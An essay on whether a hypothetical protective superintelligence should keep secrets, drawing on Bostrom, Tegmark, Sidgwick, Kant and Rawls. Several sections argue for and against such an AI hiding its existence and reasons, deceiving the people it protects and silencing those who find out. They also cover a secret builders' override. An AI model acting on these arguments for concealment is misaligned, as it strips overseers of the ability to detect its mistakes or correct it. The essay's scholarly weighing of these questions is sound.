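# Whether a Protective Superintelligence Needs Secrecy

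## What a protective superintelligence would do and what it could hide

A protective superintelligence, or guardian, is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability and is meant to protect humanity from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and other AI systems with hostile goals. The idea assumes that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. No guardian exists, but people can already examine whether one would need secrecy, because the question concerns institutions and information as much as machines. A guardian would have enemies who could benefit from learning how it works. Everyone else would also have a reason to want to know, because it would hold more power than any government has held.

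### Where the idea comes from

The political half of the idea is the singleton, which Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may fail to solve. The drawback is that a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilization, because there would be no other states to defeat it in war, take in its people or outperform it.

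Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) later gave a reason why humanity might need something of the sort. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He argues that in any large population a few people would use such a weapon, out of ideology, revenge, greed or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy even at high cost to themselves the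 "apocalyptic residual". Deterrence does not work on them. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody can say in advance how few attackers a new technology would need.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from carrying out forbidden acts, no authority can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Besides easy mass destruction, the causes may include strong incentives for states to strike first, slight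 damage by each of millions of people that adds up, or an experiment with a risk that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom sees little promise in giving up technology or changing human motives. He sees more in preventive policing that could intercept nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and in global governance that could bind states. In his sketch of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and relays suspicious scenes to human officers, who can question the wearer, send a drone or order an arrest. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

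He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, warns of "turnkey totalitarianism" and gives no overall verdict. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is heading toward easy nukes and warned against relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right, there is less reason to build a guardian or to tolerate secrets on its behalf.

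A guardian is a superintelligence that replaces both the human officers in Bostrom's sketch and the world authority above them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) had already proposed one in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* His "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than humans by roughly as much as humans are more intelligent than apes. It would be linked to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. Its goals would include blocking technologies that threaten its mission, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel dislikes the idea and compares it to government, which he also finds odious and necessary.

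One of the goals Goertzel builds into the nanny is a strong inhibition against acts that most humans would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This condition is hypothetical, so the machine would have to predict what people would think, but nobody would have to tell them anything. A nanny could therefore follow the rule perfectly while acting in complete secrecy.

An early objection was that a nanny AI would be no shortcut, because making it safe would require solving most of the problems that stand in the way of a fully friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this argument, according to the *Nanny AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality.

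Later proposals differ mainly in how much the guardian would do:

- Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, separate methods that make one AI safe from methods that make every AI on Earth safe. Their "One AI" group covers schemes in which the first superintelligence prevents the creation of others.
- Some people would have a single team with an aligned AI forcibly shut down all rival projects. *Pivotal act intentions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the arguments for this plan flawed and holds that the plan harms the institutions that espouse it.
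- Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a "bounded superintelligent authority". A constitution would confine it to a stated domain, such as monitoring existential risk. National and local institutions would keep all other powers, humans could suspend or dissolve the authority, and its mandate would need periodic renewal. Rost proposes no implementation.

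AI systems in 2026 already do some of the work a protective superintelligence would need to do, such as writing software, searching it for security holes, and interpreting video and text in bulk. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 because its researchers think people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it.

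### What a guardian would do, and against whom

A guardian would detect, forbid, intercept and repair. In the case of an engineered pandemic, detecting means noticing that somebody is assembling the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Forbidding comes earlier and applies to everyone. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored providers sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. Intercepting means stopping the shipment or sending the police. Repairing means treating the sick and closing the gap that let the attacker through.

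*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, describes a defense that runs from detection through containment to intervention. These steps need not come in that order. The paper adds that containment may already be in place before any dangerous behavior occurs, and that a restriction can block an act that nobody has detected. Secrecy may make a detector work better, because people would not know what sets it off, but a prohibition guides people only if they know what it prohibits.

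Here, an attacker is any person, state or AI that tries to cause the harm the guardian exists to prevent, or to disable or capture the guardian. The lone fanatic in the easy-nukes story is one example. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks debates about AI risk neglect this sort of danger. He sees the basic problem as the raw power that superintelligence confers and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control.

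States are a harder case because they have laboratories, spies and armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that the most powerful AIs will probably serve states that want more international influence, rather than humanity at large. Such a state might attack a guardian, or it might build the guardian itself, in which case the protector would belong to the most dangerous party.

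The last threat on the list is hostile AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares AI capable of a takeover with aligned AI that people use for defense, and concludes that the balance between them is uncertain. Even a world that had solved alignment might therefore face an existential threat. But not everyone who accepts the danger wants a single protector. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion, prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". On that view, many parties would each harden their own systems, and no one would need to watch everybody.

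### Nine things a guardian could hide

Secrecy means deliberately keeping information from people who might want it. A guardian, or the people who run it, could hide any of the following.

1. Its existence and mandate. Bostrom's 2005 note allows for a superintelligent singleton whose presence people would hardly detect in daily life. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes a similar case from the physicist Max Tegmark: a "Protector God" that hides so well that many humans doubt it exists.
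2. The rules it acts on. In the easy-nukes world, a law against one exact arrangement of glass, metal and battery would publish the recipe. The government could only ban nuclear physics wholesale and decline to explain why.
3. Its design and code. Goertzel's critics worried that the nanny's developers would secretly build in an override that made it obey them and nobody else. An outsider who could not examine the code would have little chance of finding it.
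4. Its defensive methods. An example is the set of hand movements, nearby objects and other cues that lead the Panopticon's algorithms to flag a wearer.
5. Keys and moment-to-moment random choices. The password that controls a nanny is a key. The choice of which laboratory the inspectors will visit tomorrow morning is a random choice, and it loses its value if the laboratory hears of it tonight.
6. Weaknesses not yet repaired. Suppose that a DNA provider's screening software overlooks one dangerous sequence and that the fix will take a week.
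7. Dangerous knowledge. Bostrom's term for the problem is "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information. His fictional Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains the discovery, and explaining it spreads it.
8. Data about people. The Panopticon could blur faces and name tags in its footage, and release them only when an investigation needs them.
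9. The record of its interventions. Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Secret snakes biting their own tails*, describes a precedent on a small scale: US surveillance requests that technology companies may not discuss. One result is that nobody believes a company's denial, even a true one.

Disclosing one item on the list can reveal another. A complete record of interventions, for example, would show which plots the guardian caught. An attacker who knew of other plots could work out which ones it missed, and from that guess at its methods and weaknesses. Hiding the guardian's existence would require hiding nearly everything else on the list, since a single published rule or acknowledged intervention would reveal it. Some designs could not be hidden at all, such as a system that puts a camera around everyone's neck.

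### Privacy, and hiding from whom

A guardian could also withhold data about people, but the usual reason is privacy rather than secrecy. Privacy protects the person the data describes, while a guardian's secrecy protects its operations, its operators or the public at large. A practical test is who can waive the protection. A patient can choose to publish her own medical file, but she has no authority to publish the guardian's detection methods. A guardian could maintain either privacy or secrecy without the other. It could publish its rules, code and methods and still keep every medical file sealed, or it could expose everyone's life while hiding all its own workings.

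Privacy protections can also constrain the guardian. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information the task requires. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a system, but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

For the remaining items, the need for secrecy depends mainly on the audience. Attackers read whatever the public reads, so a guardian that wants to keep a weakness from attackers must normally keep it from the public as well. It can still tell cleared overseers, meaning judges, legislators, inspectors or auditors who may see secrets on the public's behalf. The need to keep information from attackers explains hiding it from overseers too only if an overseer might leak or misuse it. That risk is serious for a master key but much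 smaller for the record of last year's interventions.

Even with overseers, a secret program is hard to debate. Sandberg, writing after the 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by the US government, described the contest as one of secrecy against openness, not security against freedom. He argued that a proper debate needs people who know the facts. If these people debate in private, outsiders suspect that the agency has captured its supervisors, but in public they must either reveal secrets or argue from incomplete information. Sandberg therefore asked oversight bodies to demonstrate that they have not been captured, can get the information they need, and use it in relevant decisions. A guardian's overseers would have to demonstrate the same things while supervising something far cleverer than an intelligence agency.

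That last difference creates a problem that disclosure alone cannot solve. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. A guardian with no secrets might still be incomprehensible, and some of what looks like concealment may only be people's inability to follow its reasoning.

There are three main positions on the nine items. Advocates of concealment say a guardian should hide its defenses, its dangerous knowledge and perhaps even its existence, because attackers learn whatever the public learns. Advocates of openness say it should publish its rules, design and record, and rely on defenses that work even against attackers who understand them, because people have no good reason to accept power they cannot examine. Advocates of secrets under public rules would let a guardian hide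 specific information, but only if openly adopted law sets what it may hide, from whom and for how long, and cleared overseers can inspect what the public cannot.

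## The case for keeping the guardian's defenses and knowledge secret

Advocates of secrecy can argue separately for hiding the guardian's defensive methods, the dangerous knowledge it holds, its reasons for banning things, and its existence. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Hiding the defenses

The argument about defenses runs as follows:

1. Every defense stops some attacks and misses others.
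2. An attacker who knows how the defense works can search in private for an attack that it misses.
3. One successful attack could be irreversible, because it could kill most of humanity or disable the guardian.
4. Therefore the guardian should hide how its defenses work.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term "enemy hazard" for the risk that an enemy who obtains information becomes stronger and so more threatening. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will return home. After an ordinary burglary, the family can change its habits and buy a better lock. After a successful attack, a guardian might get no such chance to learn from its failure.

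Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If hiding the method cut the chance per attempt to 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10 percent. A shop owner would hardly notice whether her alarm was 99.9 or 99.99 percent reliable, but for a guardian the difference could decide whether civilization survives.

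The contested premise is that knowing how the defense works helps an attacker much.

### Hiding dangerous knowledge

A guardian would also know things that could help an attacker whatever the state of its defenses:

1. To stop people from building a dangerous invention, the guardian must recognize it, preferably before anyone has built it.
2. To recognize it, the guardian must understand what makes it dangerous.
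3. Someone who obtained that understanding could use it to build the invention.
4. Secrecy can keep the understanding from people who would misuse it.
5. Therefore the guardian should keep it secret.

If this is right, the guardian's own files would be among the most dangerous objects in the world, because they might describe viruses that nobody has made. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers the potential spread of information as well as actual spread, so the hazard would begin when the guardian worked out the danger, before anybody stole a file. Bostrom describes a similar pattern in military research, where a country develops a weapon, an enemy learns about it through spies or by seeing it used, and the country faces its own invention in the next war.

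One response Bostrom mentions is to put less effort into discovering hazardous things. A guardian could not rely on this, because somebody else might explore the field it left alone, and the guardian would then fail to recognize what that person was building.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the way in which the information travels. Five of his six modes bear on a guardian:

| Hazard | What spreads | Harmless example | Example for a guardian |
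|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The answer key to next week's exam | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | A remark to a chess player that she has a winning move | News that a new kind of weapon is possible |
| Attention | Interest in something that is already public | A warning to children in December not to open the hall cupboard | A list of the threats that worry the guardian most |
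| Template | A way of working that others can copy | A bakery with an open kitchen, where a rival can watch how the staff divide the work | A surveillance system that a dictator could imitate |
| Signaling | A hidden fact about the sender | A poker player who sits up when she sees her cards | A sudden inspection, from which a laboratory can infer that the guardian suspects it |

Hiding the details may not be enough because of idea hazards. Bostrom points out that the bare idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just seeing that somebody else has succeeded helps.

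Attention hazards can arise even when every fact is public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find an effective one. If defenders talk mainly about viruses, he may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to him.

None of this means people should hide everything that carries some hazard. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* emphasizes that an information hazard is a risk of harm, so the harm may never occur, and it advises against applying the label to all of biological research. Even the ending of a film is a minor hazard to someone who has not seen it. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

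The contested premise in the argument about knowledge is that secrecy can keep it from people who might discover it for themselves.

### Hiding the reasons for a ban

A government normally explains what it forbids and why. Advocates of concealment can argue that a guardian should sometimes break with this practice:

1. Some bans would cover things that a skilled person could build if she knew roughly what to look for.
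2. A full explanation of such a ban would tell her what to look for.
3. Attackers can read any explanation that the public can read.
4. Therefore the guardian should sometimes withhold its reasons.

The argument is sound for cases like Bostrom's easy nukes, where the explanation would amount to a recipe. It hardly applies to dangers that everybody already knows about. As Bostrom notes, the genomes of smallpox and Ebola are in the public domain, so a guardian that forbade people to make these viruses could say why and reveal almost nothing. It has a reason to keep quiet only about dangers that attackers have not yet noticed, or whose importance they have not grasped. In those cases it could refuse to explain, explain in general terms, or lie.

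Refusing to explain may be the worst of these options if the ban is narrow. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and study it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, tried to ban it. An unexplained ban on one obscure chemical reaction would probably attract similar interest from more dangerous people.

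A broad ban with a general explanation would give less away. Suppose a field contains 10,000 possible lines of research, and only one leads to a weapon. If the guardian bans only that line, everyone learns which one it is. If it bans 100 lines, attackers have 100 candidates to check, but 99 harmless lines have to stop. If it bans the whole field, attackers have 10,000 candidates, but 9,999 harmless lines have to stop. In this simple model, each false lead for attackers means stopping one harmless line of research. The guardian could still honestly tell the public that some work in the field leads to a weapon of mass destruction, and hide only which work.

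A lie might hide the danger better for a while, since nobody would suspect there was anything to find. The principle of publicity holds that government should act in the open, and on one reading it forbids officials ever to conceal the real reasons for their policies. *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter of the book *Secret Government*, tries to defend this rule with arguments from the philosopher Bernard Williams, but finds that none of them rules out secret reasons and concludes that the rule lacks a compelling justification. This removes one objection to lying but does not give a reason to lie.

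Lies also cause a practical problem because people cannot apply a false reason correctly to new cases. If the guardian bans a machine because it can make a weapon, but tells the public that the machine gives off toxic fumes, an engineer who builds a version without fumes will believe she has solved the problem. The guardian must then permit the machine or invent another reason, and each new lie makes the deception easier to detect. If she had known the general reason for the ban, she would have understood that removing the fumes would not help.

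The argument justifies the guardian in withholding technical details about dangers that attackers have overlooked. It doesn't justify hiding what kind of danger a ban addresses, or keeping those details from a trustworthy overseer with clearance.

### Hiding the guardian itself

The most ambitious proposal is that people should not know they have a guardian. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes such an arrangement in its "protector god" scenario. The AI monitors all human activity and intervenes in ways that people mistake for chance. In the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war through what looked like good luck, and give people ideas for useful technologies in their sleep. Tegmark notes that the scenario resembles Goertzel's AI Nanny, except that the AI is hidden.

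The protector god hides to preserve people's sense that their lives are their own. Tegmark contrasts it with a "benevolent dictator", which Conn summarizes as an AI that everybody knows runs society. The dictator meets people's basic needs flawlessly, and most people approve of it, but many find their pleasant lives meaningless. They see no point in doing science, for example, because the AI already has the answers. The protector god aims to give people a feeling of purpose as well as safety.

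The argument from this scenario needs a moral premise as well as psychological and technical ones:

1. People's lives go better when they feel in control of them.
2. People who knew that a guardian was protecting them would lose some of that feeling.
3. A superintelligence could protect them without their noticing.
4. Secrecy can make an act right that would be wrong if people knew about it.
5. Therefore the guardian should hide its existence.

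### Whether secrecy can make an act right

Philosophers call the moral premise esoteric morality. Its classic defender is Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Their view is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. If only results matter, and publicity changes them, publicity can change whether an act is right.

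In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick with a series of cases.

Suppose a public appeal to give 10 percent of one's income to the poor raises more money than an appeal to give everything one can spare, because the stricter demand makes people cynical about morality. A consequentialist should then recommend 10 percent in public but still give more herself, and she can privately advise a friend to do the same if the friend can live up to it.

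In another case, a soldier has deserted, and the mandatory penalty is life in prison. He begs the general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know what happened, and the general trusts them. The general gives the soldier duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If other soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. The children keep their father, and because the other soldiers will not find out, nobody is worse off.

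The hardest case is a surgeon who could secretly kill a patient during brain surgery and use the organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that a consequentialist must call the killing right if the secrecy is perfect and the surgeon will never be tempted to try it in riskier circumstances. They add that real surgeons cannot know these things in advance, so it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, that they must never consider killing a patient who wants to live.

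Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism" because he thought it a morality for colonial governors. As de Lazari-Radek and Singer describe the worry, colonial administrators talk to one another and to the imperial government about how to govern, but never to the people they govern, so they tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

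De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of this and list several reasons why consequentialists should usually favor openness. Societies work better when people share a moral code and trust one another, and open discussion exposes mistakes that rulers would miss. Elites find it easy to justify their own privileges. Children have to learn morality from rules that their teachers can state openly. Most people also dislike the thought that those in authority might deceive them. But these reasons all concern consequences, so a large enough benefit from secrecy could outweigh them. They also argue that critics cannot settle the matter by defining morality as a public code, because whether a secret act can be right is itself a moral question.

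Their exchange with Brad Hooker comes closest to the problem of a guardian. Hooker is a rule consequentialist, meaning he thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. He rejects Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic and hypocritical, even where it would do the most good. But his theory lets people break the rules to prevent a disaster.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that preventing one disaster may require an act that would cause another if it became public. They imagine an army of simple-minded soldiers who can defend their country only if they always stay at their posts until someone orders a retreat. One brilliant soldier correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and flees. When a television reporter asks him why, he has to lie, because the truth might lead the others to judge for themselves and run at the first sign of danger.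 Preventing disasters is a guardian's whole purpose, so it could invoke Hooker's exception constantly. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to their attack and discusses the idea that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgment, teaching, and justifying one's behavior to others.

Sidgwick saw that his doctrine applied to itself, because if secrecy can make an act right, it is probably best that few people believe it can. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that the public should resist their conclusion. Publishing it has brought suspicion on Singer's own public advice. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Singer's moderate public advice about charity is a "noble lie", and in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* he presents an interview with Singer as confirmation. People who know that a speaker approves of hidden reasons have grounds to doubt the reasons he gives.

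### Whether the hidden protector survives these objections

A superintelligence might answer part of Williams's objection. Colonial administrators served an empire's interests and knew little about the people they ruled, whereas an aligned AI that observed everyone could know in detail what people want and would have no empire to serve. It might also keep a secret far better than Sidgwick's elite could. But if only its builders knew that the AI existed, nobody else could discover that it was misaligned or mistaken, so the builders would have to be certain of its judgment before they switched it on.

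The AI's builders threaten its secrecy because they know it exists. Tegmark suggests that a protector god could arise if its builders handed over control and the AI then hid itself and erased people's knowledge of its existence. Anyone who later discovered the truth would face what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes a person a target. He cites the death of Stalin's wife in 1932, which officials falsely attributed to appendicitis. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate later received death sentences in a trial that was supposedly about something else. A benevolent AI would presumably be gentler, but it would still have to silence people or alter their memories to preserve everyone's feeling of control.

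It is also doubtful that the feeling is what matters. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives late, she dies in peace, but on some theories of well-being her life goes worse because she is ignorant of something so important to her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer similarly point out that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, flattery harms people who want their friends to be honest about their work, even if they never find out. On this view a hidden guardian would harm everyone who wanted to know whether humanity governed itself. Sidgwick would disagree, because he thought only states of consciousness have ultimate value. The argument for a hidden guardian therefore depends on a disputed theory of well-being.

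Even people who share Sidgwick's theory can doubt that knowing about a guardian would make life feel meaningless. The benevolent dictator has that effect because it runs society and has already solved every problem. A guardian that prevented only catastrophes would leave people their work, their politics and most of their science. Few people feel that the fire department controls their lives. Tegmark describes a more limited AI, the "Gatekeeper", whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. He presents it as a way to keep humans in charge.

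To stay hidden, Tegmark points out, a protector god would also have to let some preventable suffering occur, because people would notice if disasters stopped. He compares it to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the film *The Imitation Game*, who act on only a fraction of their warnings about German submarine attacks so that Germany will not realize they have broken its codes. But the codebreakers deceive an enemy and accept some deaths to save more people later, whereas the protector god would deceive the people it protects and accept some deaths so that the survivors can feel free. It would also deny people any technology they could not reinvent for themselves, and might slow their progress to keep its own lead.

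Hiding the guardian's existence might improve security, since attackers cannot plan against a guardian they have never heard of. But a secret guardian could not tell anyone what it forbids. Most researchers would probably obey a published ban on a dangerous experiment, so a guardian that could publish one would need to stop only the few who did not. A hidden guardian would also have to sabotage the work of those who would have obeyed.

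## The case for an open guardian

People who want a guardian to publish its rules, design and record usually start from legitimacy. Power is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept it. A guardian could prevent every catastrophe and still lack legitimacy, because people who knew nothing about how it worked could not tell what else it was doing. Other arguments are that openness would help keep peace between rival states and make mistakes easier to correct. These arguments support different disclosures, and few support publishing everything.

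### Kant's test for secret rules

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states could end war. It holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule or intention behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses one of his examples, in which a large state wants to annex a small one that divides its territory. The policy would fail if the large state announced it, because small states would unite in advance or other powers would compete for the territory. Kant took this failure as a sign of injustice because he thought only a plan's injustice could explain why it would predictably turn everyone against it.

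Tegmark's protector god follows a maxim like this: "Let people believe that nobody is protecting them, so that they feel in control of their lives." Announcing the maxim would reveal the guardian and destroy that feeling, so the maxim fails. A secret override that lets the developers command the guardian also fails, because everyone else would try to stop the project if they knew. But a rule such as "stop anyone who assembles the smallpox virus" passes easily, and announcing it would help because some people would give up the attempt.

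Kant's test requires only that the guardian could announce its maxim, so a guardian whose rules would all survive publication could pass without publishing any of them. The legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on, suggests a practical remedy. Officials are most likely to adopt policies that could withstand publicity if they expect the public to hear about them.

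The test also favors the strong. Kant held that a ruler may openly threaten rebels with death, because a ruler with irresistible power has nothing to fear from the announcement. So the more powerful a despot is, the more of his maxims pass. A guardian that nobody could resist might announce that it would confiscate half of everyone's property and still be able to do it. Kant did say that passing the test does not prove a maxim just, but a test that a tyrant can pass by being strong enough offers little protection against a superintelligence. The test is most useful before anyone switches the guardian on, when people who dislike its rules can still refuse to build it.

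### Police raids and other harmless secrets

The test seems to forbid some secrets that hardly anyone minds. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafiosi would hide that day and the raid would fail. A maxim that includes the date is therefore incompatible with publicity, yet the raid is not unjust. A guardian's surprise inspection of a laboratory raises the same problem.

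One solution is to state the maxim more generally. The police, for example, can publish the rule that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. But Luban points out that the more general a maxim is, the more likely it is to still work once it is public, and Kant never says how general it should be. Suppose the courts aim at peace but pretend to aim at justice because people accept rulings they think are just. The pretense would stop working if the courts admitted it, but they could still announce that officials may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal while letting people think they are pursuing another. Similarly, a guardian could publish only the rule "do whatever protects humanity" and hide everything it did under that rule.

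Luban's more promising suggestion is to ask why publicity would defeat the policy. The defeat is a sign of injustice only if it comes about at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Mafiosi who hide from a raid merely want to escape arrest. Applied to a guardian, the two versions of the test give these results:

| Guardian's rule | Effect of announcing it | Kant's test | Luban's version |
|---|---|---|---|
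| Inspect laboratories without warning | Every laboratory knows that inspectors may come on any day | Passes | Passes |
| Inspect one particular laboratory next Tuesday | A guilty laboratory clears its benches on Monday | Fails | Passes, because the laboratory has no good reason to evade inspection |
| Hide the guardian so that people feel in control | People learn of the guardian and lose the feeling | Fails | Fails, because people would be right to feel less in control |
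| Obey the builders, whatever the published rules say | Everyone else tries to stop the project | Fails | Fails, because everyone else has good reason to object |

Luban's version allows a guardian to hide things from attackers, but not merely because the public would rightly object. It cannot settle cases where people disagree about whose objections are justified. If the guardian bans 100 lines of research to conceal the one that leads to a weapon, the scientists working on the other 99 have a real grievance, and someone has to decide whether that grievance outweighs the danger.

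### Why power should explain itself

The English jurist Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian than Sidgwick, took nearly the opposite view of secrecy in government. In *On Publicity*, he called it "an instrument of conspiracy" and thought that no regular government should make it a system. In his peace plan, excerpted in Slought's *perpetual peace a plan for peace*, he rejected secrecy even in England's foreign department as useless and harmful to both liberty and peace.

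Bentham reasoned that people who know what their rulers do can judge them, and that rulers who expect judgment behave better. John Stuart Mill added that a person who must account for her conduct has to decide beforehand how she will explain it. If she can think of no decent explanation, she may not do what she planned. This works on humans because they dislike blame. An AI might not care what people thought of it. Publicity could then restrain it only through its operators, or through people with the power to change its rules or turn it off.

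Bentham could be too optimistic about publicity. Tyler reports in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that Bentham wrote that tyranny would disappear from the earth if people knew enough about it. But many well-known tyrannies have lasted for decades because the people who knew about them could do nothing. Elsewhere Bentham was more careful. He favored the secret ballot where an open vote would expose voters to pressure from powerful people, and *Of Publicity* allows exceptions to openness, including for information that would help an enemy. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, a study of his designs for institutions, finds that he also wanted secrecy to protect critics of government from retaliation.

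Together, these views imply that the guardian should make its conduct public and let its critics stay anonymous. Anonymity would be hard to arrange if the guardian recorded everyone's conversations, because it would know who had complained about it unless some barrier it could not remove kept it from looking.

Openness can also spoil discussion. James Madison said that if the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 had met in public, members would have felt bound to stick to positions they had taken, whereas in private they could change their minds. The researchers Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that experts at central banks are less willing to voice dissent if they expect the minutes to become public. The humans who approve changes to a guardian's rules might therefore do better to debate in private, then publish their decision and their reasons.

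John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave openness a different basis. He held that people should justify political power only with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. By this standard, a guardian could not defend a ban by saying that it had discovered the true religion, even if it had. Rawls also wanted the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions to serve as public rules, and a guardian would be one of those institutions.

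- The rules must not depend on people's ignorance of them. This excludes Sidgwick's secret morality and the hidden protector.
- People must be able to find out what the rules require of them. A chemist has to know which experiments the guardian forbids, though she may not need to know the technical reason for each ban.
- People must be able to tell how far others comply, at least overall. Anyone can see that a town has little litter without knowing who dropped each wrapper. Similarly, the public could learn how many homes the guardian searched last year, and how often it found anything, without learning whose homes they were.

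The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to requirements of this kind. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was supposed to "do his bit". Nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice this required, and people could not always tell whether their neighbors, or even they themselves, were doing enough. Cohen thought that an honest effort across society was sufficient. Defenders of public rules can answer that the more people give up, the more they need to verify that nobody is exploiting them. People who accepted a guardian would give up their ability to resist it, so they would have reason to ask for more than its good intentions.

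The arguments for Rawls's view can also be challenged. One is that societies last longer when citizens can see that their institutions are just, but a guardian that needed nobody's cooperation could ignore this. Another is that people have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. That interest would remain even if the guardian never made a mistake, but critics doubt it is strong enough to justify complete openness about a guardian. It would have to outweigh some risk of extinction, and few people would accept much of that risk for a fuller explanation.

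### Trust between rivals

States care more about whether a guardian is a weapon than about whether it is legitimate. Suppose one country builds a guardian in secret and then announces that it will protect the whole world. A rival government cannot tell whether the machine also has orders to disable its army. The rival may rush to build its own superintelligence, or attack before the guardian grows stronger. This could happen even if the guardian were harmless, because secrecy would prevent its builders from proving that it was.

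The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw a similar danger in nuclear weapons. He worked with the American-British atomic project during the Second World War and warned both governments about what would follow. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) argued that whatever international authorities the world created, only "full mutual openness" could build confidence and guarantee common security. On this view, states that hand the problem to a powerful institution still need openness, because they will fear an institution they cannot see into as they feared each other.

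J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr thought people needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them. But anything that might threaten the world's security would have to be open to the world, and that would clearly include a superintelligence.

The Soviet Union tried some of this openness in the 1980s. Between 1986 and 1989, Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading adviser on nuclear arms control, started initiatives that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defense programs to international scrutiny. At the Open World Conference (2025), held for the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, the physicist Frank von Hippel described these initiatives and credited them with helping to end the nuclear arms race. How much they helped is hard to judge, because Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy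 in many other ways at the time. The example also supports only letting outsiders examine a weapons program, not publishing instructions for building a bomb.

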